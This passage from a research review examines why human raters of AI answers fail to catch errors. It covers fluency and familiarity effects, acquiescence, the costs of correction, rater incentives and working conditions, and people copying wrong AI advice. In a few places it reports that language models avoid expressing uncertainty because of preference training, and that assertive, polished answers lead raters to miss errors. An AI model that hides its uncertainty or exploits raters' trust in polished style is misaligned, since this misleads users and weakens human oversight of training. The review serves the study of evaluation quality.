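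Students in the first experiment also became surer as they went along. Between the first and second halves, their average feeling of rightness rose from 4.98 to 5.24, their rethinking time fell from 13.7 to 10.0 seconds, and the share of answers they changed dropped from 20% to 13%. In the second experiment, only the fall in rethinking time was statistically significant. Paid raters often judge many similar pairs in a row, so they too may check less over time, whether from familiarity with the task or fatigue.

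#### Text that is easy to read

If people check easy text less carefully, making text harder to read might help. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three trick problems. Those who saw the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who saw a normal font. The researchers proposed that when a problem is hard to read, people assume the problem itself is hard and think more deeply. If so, developers could make evaluators more careful by changing the font.

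*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.42 problems with the difficult font and 1.43 with the normal one. Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the difficult font. That difference came entirely from one of the three problems, which only 4 of the 20 students in the normal-font group solved. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the original normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance.

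Meyer and his co-authors also found no benefit among people with high scores on reasoning tests or people who could solve all three problems when given hints. In the studies that recorded time, the difficult font slowed people slightly, from about 50 to 53 seconds, but the extra time did not improve their answers.

The Moses question has a similar history. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) reported that a difficult font helped people notice the false premise, but also made them less likely to answer undistorted questions correctly. Meyer and colleagues put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. With the normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% with the difficult font, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This wasn't an exact repeat, because Song and Schwarz had warned their participants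 about badly formed questions.

Later studies give little reason to revive the idea. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers. *Demotivated, but still attentive* reports that difficult fonts reduced readers' motivation but didn't change how often their minds wandered or how well they understood the text. Such fonts could therefore make evaluators who read all day less motivated without making them more careful.

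These studies count against the claim that difficult text makes people reason better, but easy text may still make claims more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* cites experiments in which claims seemed truer when the colour contrast made them easier to read.

#### Claims that are familiar

The evidence for familiarity is much stronger. In a typical experiment, people read a series of statements and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust from age 5 to 80 and for many kinds of content, including trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

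Knowing that a claim is false doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites experiments that found the effect for statements that contradicted people's prior knowledge, and others that found it for highly implausible statements or after a delay of a month. The climate study found that repetition increased belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who endorse climate science. The effect is a difference in ratings, so someone can still think a repeated claim is false, but less firmly. An evaluator who has read the same false claim in twenty AI answers might likewise still doubt it, but too little to act.

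*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports, however, that the effect disappears when people focus on the accuracy of statements. Evaluators assigned to check facts may therefore be partly protected. A rater who only has to say which answer is better could easily read a familiar sentence without asking whether it is true.

Familiarity can also convince people that they know something they don't. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment by Reder and Ritter in which people repeatedly saw arithmetic problems such as 23 + 27. When 23 × 27 appeared later, the familiar numbers misled them into thinking they could remember the answer without calculating it. A reviewer who has approved a hundred similar code changes could make the same mistake with one that differs by a single symbol.

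### Does the style of AI text have the same effect?

AI answers are often fluent in the everyday sense, but in laboratory research fluency means how easy something is to process. A longer explanation, for instance, takes more effort to read. Yet Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling which answers were likely to be right.

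The effect of length may come from the amount of information rather than from ease. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment in which people had two seconds to judge whether a word puzzle had a solution. Half of the puzzles had none. People were more optimistic about puzzles whose words brought a lot of information to mind, even though that information didn't help solve them. A long AI explanation could similarly make an answer seem right by giving an evaluator plenty of material that is on topic but doesn't bear on whether the answer is correct.

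People can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In research by Rozenblit and Keil, which Ackerman and Thompson also discuss, people thought they understood devices such as bicycles and sewing machines quite well. Many realized they didn't when they had to write out how the device worked or read an expert's account. A rater who reads a smooth explanation and clicks "A is better" doesn't have to explain the answer or compare it with an expert's.

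Length and confident wording may influence people more when they don't know the subject. Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest this in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reasoning that people without expertise are worse at judging how much others know.

In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had earlier language models write answers with varying assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors. People reported fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers than the accuracy of those answers warranted. Current models write differently and make different mistakes, so the size of that effect is a poor guide to its size today.

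The problem may partly sustain itself. Steyvers and Peters write that language models seem to avoid expressing uncertainty, and they cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who trace this to training on human preferences. If raters mark down answers that admit doubt, training will produce fewer of them, and later raters will see fewer phrases like "I'm not certain about this figure" that might have prompted them to check.

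None of this establishes whether style stops evaluators from doubting an answer or helps them explain a doubt away. To find out, researchers would need to vary the style of AI answers while keeping the errors the same, and record evaluators' feeling of rightness before they reconsider. If style prevents doubt, ratings should start high. Otherwise, they should start lower and rise as evaluators read on.

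### When style is a reasonable cue

It often makes sense to trust a claim that is easy to take in. The climate study points out that a coherent, logically valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve a higher truth rating. Familiarity can also be informative, because people who seek out reliable sources see true statements more often than false ones. A human author who polished the sentences may also have taken care with the facts.

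Polish is evidence of accuracy only if right answers are polished more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of a set of answers are right, and 80% of the right answers are polished but only 40% of the wrong ones are. A polished answer then has an 82% chance of being right, so a reader is justified in trusting it more. Now suppose an AI system is also right 70% of the time, but polishes 95% of both its right and its wrong answers. A polished answer then still has only a 70% chance of being right, but a reader used to human authors may trust it as though the chance were 82%.

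Steyvers and Peters note that people use how long someone takes to respond as a cue to that person's confidence. A finished AI answer on a rating screen usually gives no such cue, and even a visible delay might only mean the server was busy.

Style is still useful for judging qualities that are visible in the text, such as clarity. A rater can also see when two paragraphs contradict each other, which means something is wrong with at least one of them. In the blood-pressure case, the tidy structure of answer A was a good reason to call it readable, but the rater could only have found out whether the trial had measured sleep by opening the source.

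## Why do people keep an answer they doubt or know to be wrong?

Risen (2016), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, argues that detecting an error and correcting it are separate processes, so a person can do the first without the second. Many theories of reasoning assume instead that people who notice an error go on to correct it. Risen looked at superstition, which is common even among intelligent, educated and emotionally stable adults. A passenger might accept that seat 13 is as safe as any other and still ask to move. Risen calls this acquiescence. Unlike a rater who has no time to look anything up, the passenger could act on the better judgement by staying in the seat.

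### Choosing against one's own better judgement

Daniel Walco and Jane Risen looked for acquiescence under controlled conditions in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2017). To count as acquiescing, a person had to have a faulty intuition, acknowledge that it was irrational, and follow it anyway. A bad choice alone was not enough, since the person might not have known better.

The paper reports four studies, and a conference poster by Walco and Risen describes three of them in detail. In one, 201 people chose between two trays of marbles and won $3 if they drew a red one. Tray A held 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, and Tray B held 1 red and 8 white. Tray B gives better odds (11% against 10%), but ten winning marbles can feel like more chances than one. The researchers asked people which tray felt luckier, which was the rational choice and which they wanted. A control group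 saw a Tray A with 1 red marble and 9 white ones, which gives the same 10% chance of winning without the larger number of red marbles.

Of the 201 people, 190 knew that Tray B was the rational choice. Among those 190, the people who saw the tempting tray did not choose it significantly more often than the control group chose theirs (p = .16), so this study met only the first two criteria. The stakes were also tiny, since choosing the wrong tray cost about three cents in expected winnings.

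The envelope study had higher stakes. People guessed which of three envelopes contained $5 and wrote their name on the one they picked. They could then swap it for the other two, which would raise their chance of winning from one in three to two in three and add $1.67 to their expected winnings. The control group chose between one random envelope and the other two without guessing first. Of the 150 people, 118 recognised that two envelopes were better than one. Even among those 118, people who had written their name on an envelope were more likely to choose one envelope over two than people in the control group (p = .025).

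The third study used blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A player who holds 13 when the dealer shows a 4 does best to take no more cards, but most players feel they should take one. The study compared this hand with another on which the right play was worth just as much and also felt right. Players who had correctly identified the rational play still went against it more often on the first hand than on the second.

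The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* summarises the fourth study, which was about American football. Participants imagined coaching a team that was ahead late in the game and had one attempt left to gain four yards. They could try for the yards or punt (kick the ball to the other team), and they saw figures showing that teams win more often when they try for the yards. Of the 205 people in the main group, 81 felt that punting was better but recognised that trying for the yards was statistically the better choice. More than half of those 81 chose to punt.

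Across the studies, between 30% and just over 50% of people with faulty intuitions acquiesced, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Those percentages exclude people whose intuitions were right from the start. In the football study, half of the 81 people with faulty intuitions acquiesced, which is only about a fifth of the main group.

It is also unclear how much these people "knew". Someone who agrees that the statistics favour going for it may still believe that this team should punt in this game. Walco seems to mean something similar in suggesting that acquiescence is more likely when people can "rationalize why this particular situation is somehow different or special". But someone who has done this has explained the doubt away. The envelope study is better evidence of people knowingly keeping a bad choice, because the odds are exact and nothing about the situation changes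 them, which leaves less room for such reasoning. A few participants may still have sincerely believed in a lucky guess.

*Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* (Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi, 2021) reports four studies in which people responded to each problem three times, to show who acknowledged the rational answer and then returned to their first one. People did this in all four studies, but the extent varied with the features of the problem and with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of trick problems that includes the bat and ball. Some of the problems resembled the one about Paul. These are weaker evidence than the envelopes, because the stereotyped answer to such a problem can be reasonable.

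In all of these tasks, choosing the better option took no more effort than choosing the worse one. People kept the worse one because it still felt right, and perhaps because they expected to regret giving up an envelope that turned out to hold the money. If raters are similar, one who has opened the source and found that the trial never measured sleep might still be drawn to answer A because it reads well. But most raters who hesitate over a citation haven't opened the source, and opening it takes time.

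### When correcting an error takes effort

Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, studied how effort affects correction in five experiments with 5,908 people. They borrowed a formula from research on mental effort:

value of correcting = (probability of success × benefit) − effort

The probability of success is the chance that trying will produce the right answer. The benefit can be money or the satisfaction of being right. The first author's eight-year-old daughter, for example, will correct simple multiplication errors for ice cream, but no reward would get her to correct much harder mathematics, because she has almost no chance of success. If there are too many multiplication problems, even ice cream isn't worth the effort. The researchers call people "rationally irrational" when they leave an error alone because, by their own judgment, the effort of correcting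 it outweighs the likely benefit.

In the first experiment, 1,210 people solved ten trick problems and then, without warning, got the same ten again. Some saw the most common wrong answer to each problem, marked as wrong, and some could earn 10p for each right answer. People given neither the hint nor the money corrected 13% of their errors. The money raised this to 16%, the hint to 23%, and the two together to 27%. Learning that an answer was wrong helped, but people still left most of their errors uncorrected because they had to work out the right answer.

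On problems they had first got wrong, people who got no hint and no money also became more confident the second time, by an average of 7 points, even though most of their answers were still wrong. An evaluator who takes a second look without new information could likewise lose a justified doubt.

In the second experiment, people were able to correct their errors if they wanted to. The 1,753 participants answered eight problems, each with two options. One problem said that Mary's father has five daughters and no sons, gave four of the daughters' names as Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and asked for the fifth. The options were "Nunu" and "Mary". In the second round, half of the participants were told whether they had been right and given the correct answer with an explanation. With or without this feedback, half of the participants could change their answers freely, and the other half had to sort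 ten words into three categories by their letters and vowels each time they changed one. In an earlier test, the sorting had taken people a little over a minute.

Those who left at least one error uncorrected then rated four possible reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Second round of Experiment 2 | Errors corrected | "It was not wrong" | "Too much time" | "Too much mental effort" | "Didn't know how" |
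|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, free to change | 21% | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| No explanation, sorting task | 18% | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Explanation, free to change | 95% | 5.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Explanation, sorting task | 85% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Among people who had read the explanation, the sorting task raised the share of errors left in place from 5% to 15%. These people had the right answer in front of them and needed only to select it and do a minute of dull work. Time was the reason they agreed with most, though their average agreement was 4.2, only just above the middle of the scale.

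Even so, they corrected most of the errors they knew about. Far more errors survived among people who had no explanation, and who overwhelmingly said their answers had not been wrong. Sirota and colleagues acknowledge that part of the jump from 21% to 95% comes from giving people the right answer. But there were only two options, so anyone who realised that "Nunu" was wrong could have picked "Mary", and few people said they kept an answer because they didn't know how to correct it. Some may have said "it was not wrong" to save face. If the results carry over to evaluators, making corrections easier will help with errors that people already recognise, but it won't do much about the larger number they believe are fine.

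The explanation didn't persuade everybody. In the group that could change answers freely after reading it, 57 people still left at least one error, and their average agreement with "it was not wrong" was 5.1. Much of the remaining 5% was therefore probably disagreement or misunderstanding, so people in this group knowingly kept few errors.

Confidence ratings revealed some of the errors that people knowingly kept. Among people who read the explanation, confidence on the problems they had first got wrong rose by 22 points when they could change answers freely, but by only 14 points when they had to do the sorting task for each change. The researchers attribute the difference to people who kept an answer they knew was wrong and reported low confidence in it. Asking evaluators how confident they are could therefore reveal some of the errors they knowingly approve, provided they have no reason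 to hide what they think.

#### Paying people to correct errors

Some people will work to give the right answer even when nobody pays them for it. In a side test, 21% chose an option that involved the sorting task when the choice didn't otherwise matter, but 68% chose it when it was also the right answer to a problem.

Paying people for corrections removed most of the remaining difference. In the third experiment, all 1,452 participants received the full explanation. They corrected 95% of their errors when changes required no extra task, 84% when each change required the sorting task, and 94% when they also received 20p per correction. At the researchers' benchmark of £5 an hour, the time spent on a typical sorting task was worth about 11p, so the payment was nearly twice that.

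People corrected fewer of their errors when they were paid for a different task. In the fourth experiment, they had 40 seconds to reconsider a trick problem and count the letter A in a grid of 100 letters, which was too little time to do both properly. They corrected 35% of their errors with no bonus, 39% with a 40p bonus for each correct problem, and 31% with the same bonus for correct counting. These differences are small, but the bonuses affected the counting much more. People counted correctly 38% of the time with no bonus, 53% when counting paid and 30% when the problem paid. Raters with a quota face a similar choice between the work their employer measures and the checking it may not notice.

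The fifth experiment let people decide how long to spend on a correction. Of 401 people given one problem, 223 failed to solve it within 15 seconds, and the researchers told them so. They could then skip it or spend up to a minute on it. Those offered 30p for a right answer set aside an average of 32 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the rest. Among those who tried again, 73% of the people offered money succeeded, compared with 50% of the others. Payment added only 3 or 4 points in the first experiment, so the results don't support a general figure for how much money helps.

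In most of these conditions the researchers told people that they were wrong, whereas an evaluator usually has only a suspicion. Sirota and colleagues assume that people weigh the downsides of correcting an answer in the same way when the only warning is their own suspicion, but they did not test this. A faint doubt might well prompt less effort than an experimenter's clear message, since it leaves open the possibility that the answer is right.

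### What a check is worth to a paid rater

The following example uses invented numbers. The rater in the blood-pressure case earns $0.75 per three-minute comparison, or $15 an hour. Opening the source and checking what the trial measured would take four more minutes, in which the rater could have earned $1.00. The rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the citation is bad. If it is bad, there is an 80% chance that this will be clear from the source, so the check has a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of leading to a correction.

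The company audits one comparison in fifty, and each error that it finds costs the rater a $10 bonus. Catching an error is therefore worth $10 × 0.02, or $0.20, to the rater. The value of checking is:

0.24 × $0.20 − $1.00 = −$0.95

The same check may be worthwhile for the developer. If a wrong label does $5 of damage to the finished system, the check is worth 0.24 × $5 − $1.00, or $0.20, even if the developer pays for the rater's time. But the rater loses money by making it. Audits alone would have to cover about 42% of comparisons before the rater gained money by checking. Otherwise the rater would have to value catching an error at a little over $4, for reasons such as pride or concern for patients. Some raters surely do, and the people who did the sorting task for nothing suggest that such motives are common, but a four-minute check takes longer than that task, and a rater may face dozens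 of doubtful citations in a day.

If the rater is already sure that the citation is bad, clicking "B" takes no more effort than clicking "A", so correcting is worthwhile even for a small benefit. The effort in a case like this goes into confirming a suspicion. People who approve an error while fairly certain of it need some other reason, such as a rule that makes them justify an unusual rating in writing, which would work much like the sorting task. For raters on an hourly wage, checking doesn't directly reduce their pay, but it may still put them behind on a target.

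#### Test questions

Companies can try to make careful work more rewarding by mixing in "golden questions", comparisons whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a rater decides how much effort to make by weighing pay against the unpleasantness of the effort. The company can't observe effort, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

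More golden questions make the estimate more precise, but they also let raters judge more exactly how little effort will earn the bonus. Because raters adjust their effort, the uncertainty over who earns the bonus shrinks much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed. The model also implies that good golden questions have clear answers and look like ordinary questions. In a test with 90 people, Liu and colleagues found that such questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "please select the first option".

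Golden questions need clear answers, which limits what they can do about doubt. Liu and colleagues select the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then review the list. A rater who hesitates over a pair might reasonably guess that it isn't a test question and that checking it carefully will earn no bonus. That guess will sometimes be wrong, because some pairs that look clear to an expert will still puzzle a rater.

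One version of their model also assumes that a rater who isn't trying picks answers at random, but a rater who saves effort by trusting the feeling of rightness wouldn't do that. This rater would do well on easy pairs and pass the golden questions, but would tend to favour the more polished answer on pairs with a hidden flaw.

#### Agreement with other raters

Companies can also check raters by how often they agree with one another, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, refer to as a standard form of quality control. This identifies people who click at random, but it can also give a rater a reason to approve a known error. Suppose the rater in the blood-pressure case has checked the source and is certain that B is better, but expects three out of four colleagues to miss the problem and choose A. If the company scores raters by how often they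 match the majority, the rater can expect a better score for choosing A. The benefit of correcting is then negative, even if correcting takes no effort. If raters who disagree also have to meet and settle on a single rating, insisting on B takes extra time and means telling colleagues that they missed something.

This only happens if the rater expects others to miss the error. When the error is easy to spot, agreement scoring rewards the people who report it. It does the most harm when one careful rater catches an error that most people miss, which is also when that rater's judgement is most valuable.

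Agreement can also be high because every rater works under the same pressure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write mainly about emotional strain, but their arithmetic applies to time pressure too. In one of their examples, a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for it then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions measures the shifted preference more precisely but doesn't remove the shift. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the corresponding figures for real raters.

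### What is known about raters' working conditions

Much of the recent reporting is about people who rate answers from Google's AI systems through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. It draws on internal documents, workers' accounts and a formal complaint, which are not equally reliable.

The best-documented change removed a way for raters to act on doubt. Earlier guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked crucial expertise to review it, such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that in December 2024 GlobalLogic passed on new instructions from Google: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. The wording comes from internal correspondence that the news site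 TechCrunch saw.

Under the old rule, a rater with no scientific training could skip a question about a rare heart condition with almost no consequences, but the new rule requires the rater to give a verdict. This may be reasonable, because a person without medical training can still judge whether an answer is clear or follows the user's instructions. The note also preserves some of the rater's doubt, but only if the people who use the rating read it. Its purpose is to declare a lack of expertise, which raters can usually recognise, as the general-knowledge questions in Mata's studies suggest. A rater who knows the subject fairly well and slightly suspects one citation would have no reason to add the note.

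The evidence on time limits is older. In 2023, Bloomberg, as quoted by OSnews, reported on documents showing that Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Six workers told Bloomberg that their tasks had become larger and more complex, and that they assessed answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. A rater with three minutes could not complete the four-minute check in the invented example, however much they cared about the result. But the documents describe work on models from 2023, and the three-minute deadline may not have been typical even then.

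One contractor in the same Bloomberg investigation described colleagues as "scared, stressed, underpaid". Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes the worker's view that a "culture of fear" was bad for quality. That view is plausible and comes from someone who did the job, but the contractor could not compare the ratings of frightened and secure workers.

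Reports on pay are fairly consistent. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* says that full-time "super raters", a group that includes writers and teachers, initially earned $28 to $32 an hour, while GlobalLogic later hired people through other contractors for $18 to $22. The Nation (2025) reports that subcontractors earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. The two accounts may rely on some of the same workers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Because these are hourly wages, a slow check doesn't reduce a rater's pay the way it does in the invented example, and being slow matters only if the employer also tracks speed.

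Job security may matter more. The Nation reports that hundreds of workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025, and that GlobalLogic classed one task lead, Ricardo Levario, as temporary for a year. Business Standard (2025), drawing on reporting by WIRED, cites one worker's estimate that nearly 80% of colleagues on the project were on contracts without benefits or paid leave. Raters who fear dismissal have good reason to approve a doubtful answer and move on if they think managers track speed and agreement, but the same fear could lead them to check more if they think managers read the ratings closely.

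Levario is also central to an allegation that GlobalLogic tried to silence its workers. Fortune (2025) reports that the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" in the same month that Levario circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and other working conditions. The resulting complaint alleges that the policy interfered with workers' legal rights. It concerns the discussion of working conditions and doesn't allege that the company punished anyone for questioning a rating.

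Conditions seem to be worse in some other countries. SOMO, a research group that studies multinational companies, summarises reports of very low wages and insecure work among Kenyan data workers in 2024. It also summarises reports that people in the Philippines who labelled data for self-driving cars were paid below the legal minimum, and cites an investigation into a crowdwork platform, used by Google in Brazil, that required workers to give up the right to take collective legal action. These reports cover several kinds of data work. Workers drawing boxes around pedestrians have different doubts from workers choosing between two medical answers, but low pay could discourage both from checking.

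Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about psychological strain. Most public evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who rank ordinary AI answers. Some workers may do both kinds of task, but there are few public figures on how many. Researchers who analyse preference data usually can't see how long a rater had been working, how heavy the workload was or when the last break came, so they can't check whether raters under pressure approve more answers they suspect are wrong.

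## What happens to doubt when an AI supplies the answer?

Most of the experiments described so far involved no AI. Recent ones suggest that seeing an AI's answer makes people far less willing to admit they don't know, even when the answer is wrong.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could type an answer, say they didn't know or leave the box empty. Some could also consult an AI.

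Following AI advice is usually sensible, so if people with a good AI stop saying "I don't know", they may simply know more than before. To rule this out, the researchers needed an AI that was nearly always wrong. They chose questions about details too minor for people to write about much online, because a model trained largely on online text would have seen little about them. Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in the experiments, got almost all of the questions wrong. For example, its answer for Monica's car was a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest.

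In Study 1a, people without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so for Study 1b the researchers recorded three wrong replies to each question and showed one of them to anyone who asked. In that study, people without the AI suspended judgment on 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it.

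| Study | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid (812 people in Study 2) | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid (843 people in Study 3) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
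| 4, unpaid, advice always shown (853 people in Study 4) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy, advice always shown | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although those with the AI gave far fewer right answers. The lower average seems to include questions that people declined to answer. But even if they rated all of those at zero, their average for the questions they answered would be only about 36.

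#### Paying for accuracy

In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. By the figures in the table, paid participants in Study 2 lost about 1.3 cents per question without the AI and 6.4 cents with it.

Payment had only a modest effect on suspension. It made no significant difference in Study 2. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment at every question, it raised suspension by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 points with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but none of the three studies supported the prediction. Payment also made people consult the AI a little less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3.

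Study 4 most closely matches what a rater sees, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it. Suspension of judgment among unpaid participants fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI. Payment doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14% when the advice was on screen, but made no difference when it wasn't (one summary sentence in the paper reverses this).

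#### What the count of "I don't know" leaves out

Without an AI or payment, people suspended judgment on 17% of the questions in Study 2 and on 32% to 44% in the other studies. Study 2 was the only one that asked for confidence, and the researchers suggest that the rating may have encouraged people to guess. This explanation is plausible because dropping the rating was the main change for this group between Studies 2 and 3, though the two studies recruited different people. Someone with a confidence scale can type "green", mark 20 and feel they have been honest, since they have expressed their doubt in the rating instead of the answer.

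The researchers also counted hedged guesses such as "green?" as answers. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that some of the people counted as not suspending judgment had expressed doubt in writing. Similarly, a label of "A is better" doesn't record any doubt the rater had.

The marking was also lenient. "A car" counted as a right answer for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown and blue were all accepted for the color of a turtle in another film. Because people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they gave up right answers they knew or could have reached. That must have happened to some extent, but a person who would have typed "a car" and instead copied "Fiat 500" also went from right to wrong, and gave up only a vague guess rather than knowledge of the film.

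### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Puzzles are a better test of whether people examine what an AI tells them than questions about facts such as the colour of a film costume, which people can't work out by thinking harder. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven problems like the one about the bat and ball. In most cases, people also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

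In the first experiment, 121 people with no assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. The other 238 had the assistant, and they got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded mainly people's answers rather than how closely they scrutinized the AI's output, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

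When people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they followed its answer in 79.8% of cases in the paper's first experiment and 73.2% across all the experiments. In the pooled data, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in the remaining 7.1%. People in the first experiment opened the chat on only about half of the problems, so they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42% of all the problems for which the assistant was faulty.

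Even that overstates how much the assistant changed people's answers. Its wrong answer was one that many people think of anyway, and people without it got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who thought of "10 cents", opened the chat and read "10 cents" would count as following it. The faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14 points over all problems, which comes to about 27 points for the 53% on which people consulted it. If those people would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, a rough calculation suggests that the assistant caused about a third of the wrong answers they copied, and that they would have got the other problems wrong without it.

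#### Confidence in copied answers

People who fall for a trap problem are usually a little less confident than they would be without the trap, and an AI that agrees with their wrong answer could remove that doubt. The confidence ratings fit this idea. In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

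In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each problem. Their average confidence was 82.2% when the assistant was available and 77.5% on the one problem where it wasn't. Confidence did not differ significantly between problems where the assistant was right and those where it was wrong. This comparison is close to the usual test of error sensitivity, which looks for a drop in confidence after an error. However, it includes problems on which people never opened the chat, so it could hide a small drop among those who did.

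People were still more likely to be right when they were more confident, with the odds 22% higher for each extra 10 points of confidence. For example, if half of the answers given with 70% confidence were right, about 60% of those given with 90% confidence would be.

#### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit did (72.3% and 74.6%). But in the pooled data, the share of people who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points under the deadline, to 6.2%. The deadline did little to make people more trusting, but it left those who distrusted the assistant less able to find the right answer themselves. A limit of three minutes per answer may affect raters similarly.

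In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers that they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed the AI's right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't become suspicious of all its answers.

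This is a bigger change than payment alone made in the film studies. Feedback is a likely reason, since a person who copies an answer and is told "incorrect" learns that the assistant makes mistakes. But the experiment combined feedback with payment, so it can't show which one mattered. The puzzles were also easier to check than the film details. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". An important difference is that evaluators seldom find out which of their approvals were wrong.

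### Confidence before and after advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a dinner party or a team retreat. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after each plan, which can show changes that ratings taken only at the end would miss. The advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers had removed at least one important step from it. They offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, so people had some reason to look for gaps.

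In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they did so for 81% of the events. Only 15% of the plans written with advice included the step missing from it, compared with 30% of those written without advice. People who declined the advice may have been better planners to begin with, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or not. This time the advice left out three steps. People with advice included 18% of these steps and people without it included 25%, so the advice kept some people from thinking of steps they would otherwise have included. The advice still helped overall, as plans written with it covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people working alone.

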